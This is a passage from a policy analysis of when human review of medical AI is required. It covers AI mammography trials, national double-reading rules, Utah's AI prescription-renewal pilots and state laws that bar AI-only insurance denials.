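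Much of the gain in detection came from the alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. A screening programme could keep the alerts and still have radiologists read every examination, so this gain doesn't by itself justify leaving normal examinations unread. The case for the human check depends on what radiologists added by reading the examinations labelled normal. They recalled 1,905 of these women and found cancer in 20.

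Reading the examinations labelled normal thus corrected 20 errors but led to 1,885 needless recalls. By the previous section's break-even reasoning, that was worthwhile only if missing a cancer is more than 94 times as bad as a needless recall, even before counting the radiologists' time. Many people would accept that ratio, since a late diagnosis can be fatal and most needless recalls end without a biopsy. But the time required is the larger drawback. At the measured average of 39 seconds per examination, reading them all just once would take nearly 1,700 hours, or 84 hours for each cancer found.

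More attentive radiologists might have found more than 20 cancers. In the control group, where radiologists worked without the AI software, there were 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that the AI had rated normal, almost twice the rate. Seeing the label "normal" may have made radiologists less vigilant, an example of automation bias. But the groups were not randomised, and the numbers are small enough that chance could explain much of the gap.

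Neither count includes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. The best evidence on those comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. The AI estimated each woman's risk from her mammogram and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One or two radiologists then read the mammogram, depending on the risk.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that AI would count as no worse if the upper end of the confidence interval was below 1.20, which it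 narrowly was.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI (82 instead of 93), but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The evidence on sensitivity is stronger. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and did not cause more false alarms. It also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

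MASAI therefore supports removing the second radiologist for low-risk mammograms, and many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening. The trial provides little evidence about removing the first radiologist too, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. PRAIM includes a calculation for that step but did not test it in a trial.

### What national rules still require

A CE mark allows Vara to sell its system, but screening programmes must still follow national rules. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram as standard, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*.

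The Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), which decides what Germany's statutory health insurance covers, also sets binding rules for cancer screening. Its *Richtlinie des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über die Früherkennung von Krebserkrankungen* (2026) requires two doctors to read each mammogram independently, without knowing each other's result. If they disagree, they settle the case in a conference with the doctor in charge.

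G-BA's *Beschlussentwurf des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über eine Änderung der Krebsfrüherkennungs-Richtlinie (KFE-RL)* (2026), a draft amendment for October 2026, would lower the starting age for screening from 50 to 45 but leave the two-doctor rule unchanged. Vara says more than half of the German screening programme runs on its software. Its certificate covers reporting without a doctor's reading, but the two-doctor rule does not allow this in the programme.

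The German check rests mainly on the capability ground. Its declared aim is to reduce deaths from breast cancer while limiting the burden of screening. Few rules that require a human check collect as much evidence as this directive on whether the humans are good enough to achieve its aim. Each reader must normally read the mammograms of at least 5,000 women a year and assess an annual set of test cases. Readers also receive figures on their own false positives and false negatives every six months.

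A rule with this justification should change when a system does better than the readers, and some German experts think it is time to change the requirement for a second human reader. Alexander Katalinic, who co-wrote PRAIM, told a conference that human double reading is no longer necessary when radiologists use AI, AuntMinnieEurope reports. AI has the potential to take over some of the double reading with at least equal results, according to a German medical guideline quoted by DocCheck.

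One regional scheme for breast diagnosis, in Schleswig-Holstein, already allows the second reading to be left out if the AI and the first radiologist both consider a case normal, according to AOK (2025), a German health insurer. National screening faces a further obstacle because AI mammography still has no clear route to reimbursement in routine care, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Röko 2026* (2026). The 5,000-woman minimum would also need revising if AI cleared more than half of the mammograms, since the same number of readers would have far fewer to read.

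British law requires human sign-off on a different ground, mainly liability. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, which apply to mammograms as well as chest X-rays, currently require a human operator to sign the final report. Nash and colleagues conclude that reporting without a human reader is therefore illegal in the UK. A more accurate system would still not meet the requirement, because the regulations require an identifiable person for each role in an examination.

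The requirement for a doctor's review would be hard to drop while nobody has settled who is responsible for an autonomous system's mistakes. Some people argue that it should be the manufacturer, others the hospital. The instructions for current radiology software typically make the clinician responsible for every decision, which makes little sense if no clinician has seen the image.

### The dispute over autonomous reading

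Radiologists disagree about how much reading they should leave to AI. In *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, Carey describes a December 2025 debate in which the chest radiologist Saurabh Jha compared a chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, which no pathologist confirms before release. Jha regards the X-ray as one piece of data for the treating doctor. For X-rays taken at the bedside, he would have AI report only the position of tubes and lines, whether the lungs are better or worse aerated, and whether a lung has collapsed.

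His opponent, Warren Gefter, replied that AI was not accurate or comprehensive enough to interpret chest X-rays alone. Some systems had described an artificial hip on a chest X-ray or referred to earlier scans that did not exist. Gefter also argued that autonomous reading needs a reliable way to continuously detect any drop in performance, and that none existed. Nine months later, Vara received its certificate largely because of ATMON, which is at least a partial answer to that objection.

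Gefter and Jha disagreed less than the format suggested. Gefter accepted that AI does well at narrow tasks, such as identifying normal X-rays or screening for tuberculosis in places with many cases and few doctors, and said it was already being used autonomously for such tasks. Jha's comparison with a blood count works best for these tasks, because the system gives a simple answer that staff can audit. It works less well for a full written report, which can contain a dozen separate statements.

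However, even a "normal" result can mislead. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. A radiologist can recommend one after reading the referral letter, but a system that receives only the image doesn't have that history. Nash and colleagues also cite studies in which AI was less sensitive for patients from ethnic minorities, so good average performance may hide poor performance for some groups.

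Better systems could overcome these objections about capability, but another of their concerns would remain. If AI removes the easy cases, radiologists will spend their days on difficult ones, and may become more tired and less sure of what normal looks like. Trainees would also see fewer normal X-rays. Returning some cleared X-rays to the pile for practice would remedy this without requiring a radiologist to approve them all.

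Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 per cent of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5 per cent endorsed its autonomous use. This is weak support for requiring a doctor's review on grounds of legitimacy, because preferring a human reader doesn't entitle patients to one. A woman whose mammogram is cleared by AI isn't being refused anything, and her main interest is in the result being right. She also has an interest in knowing how the result was produced, which supports Nash and colleagues' recommendations to label AI reports and let patients opt out.

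### Draft reports and advice software in the United States

American companies are also developing AI that writes a full draft report for a radiologist to correct and sign. Two such tools received "breakthrough" designation from the FDA in 2026. The first, Aidoc's First Read, drafts reports on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The second, from Harrison.ai, was announced in November and also uses the patient's history and earlier scans.

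The FDA's breakthrough device designation gives a company closer contact with the agency's reviewers, but not permission to sell the device. Only 16 per cent of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation, according to Harrison.ai's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). By August 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device built purely on generative AI, according to Chambers' law-firm guide *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026).

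Harrison.ai reports that its drafts cut reporting time by 49 per cent in a pilot study. In internal tests, the drafts also included on average 63 per cent of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist missed. This suggests that the AI and the radiologist make partly different errors, which they must do for either to be a useful check on the other. But these results do not show how many of the draft's errors the radiologist would catch.

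Radiologists may have many errors to catch. Eun Kyoung Hong, who was asked to judge the debate between Jha and Gefter, led a study in which up to 20 per cent of AI-generated reports contained unsupported statements. She also cited a trial of nearly 12,000 chest X-rays in which AI drafts cut the average reading time from 189 to 160 seconds, with no significant difference in the quality of the final reports. That 15 per cent saving is much smaller than Harrison.ai's, perhaps because checking a draft carefully takes time. For now, it is easy to justify requiring a radiologist's signature on these reports on capability grounds.

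American law is less strict about software that only gives advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software is not a medical device, and so does not need FDA review, if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or published guidelines. It must use that information to support a health professional's decisions. And it must let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that he or she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

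For example, a program that recommends an antibiotic may be exempt if it shows the doctor the laboratory result, the patient's allergies and the guideline it applied, but not if it gives only the name of the drug. ChestLink could not qualify because it analyses images, however well it explained its results.

The last condition depends only on what the software makes possible, so a program does not become a device even if a doctor accepts every recommendation within two seconds. In effect, the law drops the regulator's check because doctors can check the software's recommendations themselves, on the assumption that they will notice bad advice. The experiments on automation bias make that assumption doubtful, since even doctors trained to evaluate AI critically did worse when its advice contained errors.

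The FDA's January 2026 guidance took some decision-support functions out of device regulation, according to Chambers. The 2022 version called for exempt software to offer several options, partly because people tend to over-rely on a single answer. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that makes a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate.

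### AI-written notes

AI now writes many of doctors' notes on their patients. "Ambient" tools, or AI scribes, listen to a consultation and draft the note. Chambers reports that they spread from pilot projects to major American health systems in barely two years. In one study, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from about 52 to 39 per cent after 30 days of use.

A clinician still has to sign entries in a patient's medical record. In American hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, federal rules require the person responsible for a service to authenticate the entry about it. Legal problems can remain after the signature. Patients in California have brought proposed class actions alleging that health systems recorded their consultations without the consent state law requires.

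The Next Web reports that in August 2026 Healthwatch, which represents patients in England, found that AI scribes were getting diagnoses wrong in NHS records. The error rates given earlier for speech recognition notes can't be applied to today's scribes, which make different mistakes because they summarise a conversation instead of transcribing dictation.

Doctors who sign notes have a big advantage over most reviewers of AI because they were in the room. They should notice if the draft mentions chest pain that the patient never described, at least if they read it soon afterwards. Omissions are easier to overlook, and the software cannot record anything that nobody said aloud, such as a swelling that the doctor felt but didn't mention.

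The doctor's signature is therefore required for reasons of both capability and liability, and their relative importance differs between parts of the note. An accurate AI scribe may soon record the patient's account of the symptoms more reliably than a tired doctor can remember it, and a hospital could then audit a sample of these accounts instead of having a doctor approve each one first. The diagnosis and treatment plan are the doctor's own decisions. Software can record that the doctor said "probably viral", but only the doctor can confirm that this was the diagnosis and answer for it if the patient turns out to have pneumonia.

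## How did Utah remove the doctor from some prescriptions?

Utah has begun to let software renew prescriptions. Unlike a doctor who signs an AI-written note, the doctor responsible for these renewals has never met the patient. American state and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, as Perrone (2026) explains in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, so Utah had to find a way around its own rules. The system, made by a start-up called Doctronic, covers about 190 common drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A renewal costs the patient $4.

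Utah planned to remove the doctor in stages. In the summer of 2026, seven months after the launch, a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

### An agreement not to enforce the law

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can set aside state rules for a limited time so that companies can test AI products. The agency that enforces the rules in question must also sign any such agreement. In this case that was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses the state's doctors. The two agencies and the company, Doctronic, signed the office's 12-month *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* in October 2025.

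Under the agreement, the Division promises not to act against unlicensed practice while Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions on the agreed terms, but the agreement does not change the law or license the software. Other laws still apply, including federal law, privacy law and the law that lets injured patients sue. Doctronic must obtain any other permits itself, and its executives would not say whether they had sought FDA permission, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

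Every renewal still has a doctor as its named prescriber. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a licensed doctor approves each one, either directly or through a protocol that doctors set for the AI. The office describes this doctor as accountable for the order and says the licensing standards for such doctors are unchanged. But under the agreement, the Division will not enforce its professional conduct rules against a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber.

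Once doctors stop approving renewals in advance, the doctor's name on a prescription no longer counts as human sign-off, because the prescription takes effect whether or not that doctor has seen it. A patient could still sue, but the doctor has no chance to refuse the renewal, and the agency that would normally discipline a careless prescriber has agreed not to.

### From request to pharmacy

Suppose a man has run out of amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug on the list. He opens an account on Doctronic's website, and an outside company verifies his identity, which stops him from collecting the same drug through several accounts. He photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the picture and checks that the name matches his. If it can't do both, he can't continue and gets an address for technical support.

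Next, the software searches Surescripts, a national prescription database, for a more recent version. If his doctor has since changed the dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. Otherwise the software asks what he takes the drug for, whether it is working and whether he has noticed side effects. It also asks about other medicines and supplements, allergies, new illnesses and any blood tests he should have had.

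The software compares the patient's answers with clinical guidelines, then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers him to a doctor. He can also ask for a doctor at any point. The software may not change the dose or start a new drug, and after a limited number of renewals the patient must see a clinician in person or by video. Doctronic tells the pharmacist that an AI issued the renewal, and a pharmacist who has doubts can send it to one of the company's doctors. At every stage of the pilot, therefore, at least one professional handles each prescription before the patient takes the drug.

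### Three phases, and what the 250 counts

The agreement reduces doctors' review of the AI's renewals in three phases. In phase one, which covers the first 250 patients, doctors review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and doctors review every one afterwards. In phase three, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The signed agreement requires doctors to review every renewal in phase two, although Fierce Healthcare reports that they check only 10 per cent.

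Reviewing renewals afterwards suits this task fairly well, because a doctor who spots a mistaken 90-day renewal within a week can call the patient and stop them from taking most of the doses.

Each group of medicines in the pilot now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Originally, the whole pilot was to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. The office must still approve each move. The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) also counts prescriptions in each drug class, but the agreement counts patients.

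The new rule makes phase one much longer. The drug list has nine classes, so if those are the groups, doctors will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last class advances. The rule is also safer, because many easy renewals for allergy tablets can no longer qualify the system to renew blood thinners. Still, 250 cases per group are too few to reveal a rare error. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure but sets no pass mark.

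### Which drugs the list leaves out

The signed list has 192 entries, including statins, antidepressants and contraceptives. It leaves out controlled substances because of the risk of abuse. It also leaves out short courses of antibiotics and injectable drugs. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle calls the exclusion of injectables a deliberate safety decision.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is the most important exclusion because the database of past prescriptions contains no test results. But the list still includes levothyroxine, for thyroid disease, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, which both need blood tests for safe use, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). It also includes metformin, a diabetes drug, although the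 memorandum notes that kidney tests are relevant to renewing it.

The office has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

### The first results

The fullest figures come from data that Doctronic gave the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained them, and the radio station KUER published them on 22 October 2026 in "Utah's AI prescription pilot mindset is more tech bro than doctor, critics say". According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both doctors disagreed with the AI and the case raised a safety concern. Doctronic reports 97 per cent agreement with doctors and no adverse events.

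The 97 per cent figure is more generous than it sounds. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases during the first five months, and the first company doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. The 97 per cent counts every case in which either doctor found the renewal appropriate. Renewals that the first doctor accepted were not reviewed again, so the second review could only raise the figure.

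The AI recommended renewal in 72 of every 100 cases. The first doctor questioned six or seven of these recommendations, and both doctors questioned about two. The AI referred the other 28 cases to a doctor, and reviewers thought about nine of those referrals were overcautious. The AI had completed a much smaller share of requests than 72 per cent by September, probably because many requests ended before it reached a decision, for example when the drug was not on the list.

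These figures also allow a rough estimate of the value of the first doctor's review. If the second doctor was always right, the first doctor delayed about six sound renewals and stopped three doubtful ones for every 100 recommended. The review therefore caused more errors than it prevented, but a request for more information usually means only a short delay for the patient. Leaving aside the doctor's time, the review was worthwhile if a bad renewal is more than twice as harmful as that delay. This is likely for a blood thinner but less likely for a vitamin tablet.

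Agreement with doctors shows only that they would have made the same decision from the same information. The reviewers judged each renewal on what the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention failing kidneys, the AI and the doctor could agree and both be wrong. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and were reviewing a recommendation the AI had already made, so automation bias may have influenced them.

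High agreement is also easy to reach when most requests are routine. If doctors would approve 95 of every 100 requests, software that approved everything would agree with them 95 per cent of the time without catching any unsafe renewals. The American College of Physicians similarly wrote in a letter about the pilot that agreement rates alone do not establish that the system is safe for independent use.

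The state interprets the results more favourably. Its slides for the medical licensing board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, say that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other, and that most disagreements involved mild risks. That rate of agreement is about the best this measure can show, since no system could consistently agree with doctors who disagree among themselves. But the reviewers see only what the AI collected, so the measure doesn't compare the AI with a family doctor who has the patient's records.

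Evidence about patients' health is scarcer. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found potential vulnerabilities, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The state has since begun checking Doctronic's figures with help from ten volunteer clinicians.

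### The case against the pilot

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the state announced it, more than ten weeks after the parties signed it. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill needs a new clinical judgment, because the dose may need changing, side effects may have appeared or the drug may have stopped working. Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the board, has said that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months.

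The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor was reviewing every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. They also described the lighter checks planned for later. But the board's main objection was to renewals without a doctor's prior review, and the state's main reason for continuing will no longer apply once phase two begins. The board and the office have since formed a joint working group.

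In *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, a critique published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026, Jaiswal and colleagues note that the public documents do not show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic. For example, a rule that refers patients with low potassium to a doctor does not help a patient who doesn't know his potassium is low. A better model would still need access to the records to solve this problem.

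Michelle Mello, a health-law professor at Stanford, adds that a renewal appointment is also a chance for preventive care, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. For example, a patient renewing blood-pressure tablets may also book a cancer screening. She nonetheless considers most of the drugs on the list low risk.

### The state's answer

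In its memorandum of 6 May 2026, the office considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's health record. It accepts that a full record would support better decisions, but its main argument is that ordinary refills often happen without one. Doctors covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests with little attention to each. Telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never treated, usually without earlier records. In Utah, a pharmacist may already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without a doctor's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.

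This comparison weakens the case for requiring a doctor's approval on grounds of capability. If a doctor approves a refill in a few seconds without opening the record, removing that doctor loses very little. But by the memorandum's own account, precise national data on how carefully doctors review refills are limited. The pilot does not fill this gap, because it compares the AI with Doctronic's reviewers rather than with ordinary practice. A better test would follow similar patients who renew their prescriptions in the usual way.

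The office acknowledges another weakness in its argument. Emergency doctors can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know the customer, but Doctronic's AI has only typed answers and a list of past prescriptions. The pilot also covers long-term illness, where a patient's history matters most. The office counters with an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Easier renewals could prevent some of those deaths, but nobody has yet measured whether the pilot does.

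In the memorandum, the office rejected a rule requiring either the patient's record or a free video appointment with a clinician. It feared that this would shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up 22 per cent of Utah's adults by one estimate. That worry seems overstated, since the free appointment was available to them too. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of the two and record why some decline.

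The office justified the softer rule partly by saying that the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most. Yet the same memorandum proposes extra checks, including blood tests, for several drugs still on it:

- For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots, the AI would ask about bleeding, recent or planned procedures and interacting drugs before every refill. Any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. The first supply would last 30 days, patients would see a doctor at about day 90 and twice a year after that, and no refill would go out without current laboratory results.
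- For steroids such as prednisone, the AI could not renew short courses of decreasing doses. Long-term users would see a doctor at day 60 and then every three months.
- For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, Doctronic would need a recent blood test around the time of the first refill, and the patient would see a doctor at day 90.

With these changes, the pilot would still require a doctor for the riskiest drugs, but the doctor would check on the patient at regular appointments instead of approving each refill. This addresses much of the licensing board's objection, because a doctor who sees the patient and the test results twice a year may well catch more problems than a doctor who approves every refill from a summary.

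The memorandum also criticises Doctronic's terms of service. These stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and no longer applying the other two terms to renewals. It reasoned that a company that helps issue prescriptions exercises the kind of judgment for which doctors can be sued.

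In August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that denied the relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. The agreement with the state preserves a patient's legal remedies, but such terms can make them hard to use. The office now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. Doctronic says it has such a policy. Self-insurance protects patients less, because a start-up that pays claims from its own funds may run out of money.

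### New prescriptions and other pilots

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced several more pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). One of them lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. This is a bigger step than renewal, which relies on a doctor's earlier diagnosis, because Nolla's AI makes the diagnosis itself.

The state has therefore limited the possible harm. Nolla's AI may choose only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects. It must also block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

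According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), doctors must check the AI's work in three stages. They approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards for patients up to the 500th, and then check a weekly sample. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must review every case, which is true of the first stage but not the last.

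The AI can leave the first stage only if its decisions match doctors' decisions at least 95 per cent of the time over hundreds of cases and it misses no exclusions. If a patient suffers a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and doctors immediately return to reviewing everything.

The pass marks differ between pilots. Legion Health's AI renews some psychiatric drugs and must refer any patient who shows signs of suicidal thinking or mania. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, its decisions must match doctors' in more than 98 per cent of its first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Doctronic would have missed the first standard even on its own figure of 97 per cent. Doctronic's list includes antidepressants and blood thinners, for which a lower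 mark would be harder to justify than for acne creams.

Another company, August AI, has permission to renew existing prescriptions. Expect Fitness may use AI to assess patients and guide them through physiotherapy exercises. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state has also signed agreements with two of its large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health. Earlier agreements covered a mental-health app for teenagers and a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions, according to the National Law Review.

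About 40 more proposals were waiting when the state prepared its slides for the licensing board. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello has warned of this kind of growth, in which approving one limited use soon leads to many more.

All these agreements are temporary, so Utah will eventually have to change its law or let the old rules apply again. The slides outline several possible permanent systems. One would keep AI under a doctor's supervision. Another would treat it more like a new doctor, with an evaluation by the FDA, a "digital residency" monitored by the state and continuing discipline by the licensing division.

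## Why may an insurer's system approve treatment but not refuse it?

Utah lets software renew prescriptions but is stricter about refusing treatment. From January 2027, anyone who refuses a treatment request on medical grounds for a Utah health insurer must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from an AI or any other source. *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (National Law Review, 2026) describes this law and new ones in Georgia, Iowa and Washington. All four restrict refusals but leave insurers largely free to automate approvals.

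The laws mainly concern prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides before a treatment whether it will pay. For example, a surgeon who wants to operate on a patient's back sends the insurer the surgical plan and relevant records. The insurer compares them with its criteria, then approves the operation, asks for more information, refuses, or agrees to cover a cheaper treatment.

The main test is whether the treatment is "medically necessary". Insurance contracts traditionally defined this loosely, for instance as care "consistent with generally accepted practice parameters" (Schwarcz and Monahan, *Rules of Medical Necessity*, 2021). Two competent doctors can disagree about whether an operation meets that standard, so a wrong refusal is harder to identify than a wrong blood test result.

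### The wording of the state laws

Under California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), an insurer's software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so. Software can probably approve treatment, because one clause requires a clinician only for refusals and modifications. However, another sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to these clinicians, which could be read to include approvals.

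Washington's law is clearer. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), which passed with no votes against it, lets insurers use algorithms to "process and approve prior authorization requests", but forbids using them "without human review to deny care" as medically unnecessary. AI may not be the "sole means" of refusal, so a doctor may still start from the software's recommendation to refuse.

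From January 2027, the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* bars software from issuing an "adverse determination" to a patient until a person has conducted a review in which a "clinical peer participates". This wording could allow the peer to take part without making the decision, although the software may not "supersede the judgment" of that peer.

The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) has the broadest ban. Under it, AI "may not deny, delay or modify health care services", and the ban doesn't mention medical necessity. Insurers must also tell the state each quarter whether they used AI or other software in their refusals. ResourcePro's *Maryland Updates Insurance Carrier Reporting* gives 30 January 2026 as the due date for the first report on the new form.

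The rule that only a clinician may refuse treatment is older than these laws. Mary Kwei, an official at Maryland's insurance regulator, notes in *Use of AI for Utilization Review Denials* that the state has long allowed only physicians to make adverse decisions. California also had a clinician requirement already. Legislators therefore extended to software a restriction that already applied to an insurer's clerks, rather than inventing the asymmetry because they distrusted AI.

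### Federal rules and the Medicare pilot

The federal government has a similar rule for Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare coverage. If an insurer expects to refuse all or part of a request as medically unnecessary, a physician or other health professional with suitable expertise must first review the decision, according to FindLaw's *Organization determinations*. The rule does not require this review for approvals.

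Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required prior authorisation. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR in six states, covering services it considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private companies use AI to screen the authorisation requests. Doctors may skip the request, but a company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

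Medicare's *WISeR Participant Guide* (CMS, 2026) requires a clinician to confirm that a request fails Medicare's criteria before the reviewing company refuses it. The guide doesn't require this for approvals. The doctor who made the request can resubmit it any number of times and, when doing so, ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise.

This safeguard does not prevent delay. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that in February CMS told the New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days instead of the required three. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes. CMS also questioned "denial patterns" at the Washington contractor, Virtix Health. A survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures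 that patients used to complete in about two weeks.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS and obtained about 1,000 pages of records. Writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) says the records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of patient harm. Hanson points out that the warning letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed.

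The pilot reduced treatment in its first six months. Use of steroid injections fell by about 15 per cent relative to other states, and use of other targeted services by about 20 per cent, according to Levin-Scherz (2026) in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. Use of untargeted services did not change significantly. Levin-Scherz describes the targeted services as low-value but accepts that some patients might benefit from them. The figures do not show how many of the patients who went without might have benefited.

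WISeR may not last, because its funding depends on a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026. In July, the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR.

### What review has meant in practice

Over two months in 2022, doctors at the insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 claims that an algorithm had screened. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Press reports revealed these figures in 2023, and Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall prior authorization bill heard in house committee* (2026) repeats them in support of the state's new law.

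Cigna has defended the process as a way to pay for routine services faster, and has said it applied only after treatment. The patients had therefore received their care but could still be left with the bill. Since a doctor approved each refusal, a law that required only a doctor's approval would not have changed the process.

In the main court case, filed in November 2023, patients' families allege that UnitedHealth used an algorithm to predict how long patients would need care after leaving hospital, and relied on those predictions to stop paying for that care too early. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

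According to Chambers, by August 2026 the court had let the breach of contract claims proceed because the policies promised that clinical staff would make coverage decisions. The court found that federal Medicare law overrode most of the other claims, but it ordered UnitedHealth to disclose a broad range of information about the algorithm. It has not decided whether the allegations are true. Because the surviving claims depend on the insurer's own promise, an insurer could avoid similar claims by rewriting its policies, but the federal rule on refusals would still apply.

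Appeals are a poor guide to how many refusals are wrong. Josh Becker, the state senator who sponsored California's bill, said that insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed fewer than 0.2 per cent of them (West Hawaii Today, *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance*, 2025). Even if every appeal had succeeded, that would not show how many of the other denials were wrong.

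Patients appeal more often in Medicare Advantage. KFF, a health-policy research group, found that in 2023 they or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of refused requests, and that insurers fully or partly reversed about 82 per cent of those refusals. That rate can't be applied to all refusals, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a determined doctor. Insurers reversed about 10 per cent of all refusals and upheld about 2 per cent on appeal, and nobody appealed the remaining 88 per cent. Insurers also reverse some refusals because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time, so the original refusal may have been reasonable.

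### What justifies the asymmetry

One justification is that a wrong refusal usually does more harm than a wrong approval. Suppose a wrong refusal does $10,000 of harm to a patient, while a wrong approval wastes $1,000. Suppose also that the software is wrong in 5 per cent of its refusals and 5 per cent of its approvals, and that a reviewing doctor corrects 60 per cent of the wrong decisions but wrongly changes 10 per cent of the correct ones.

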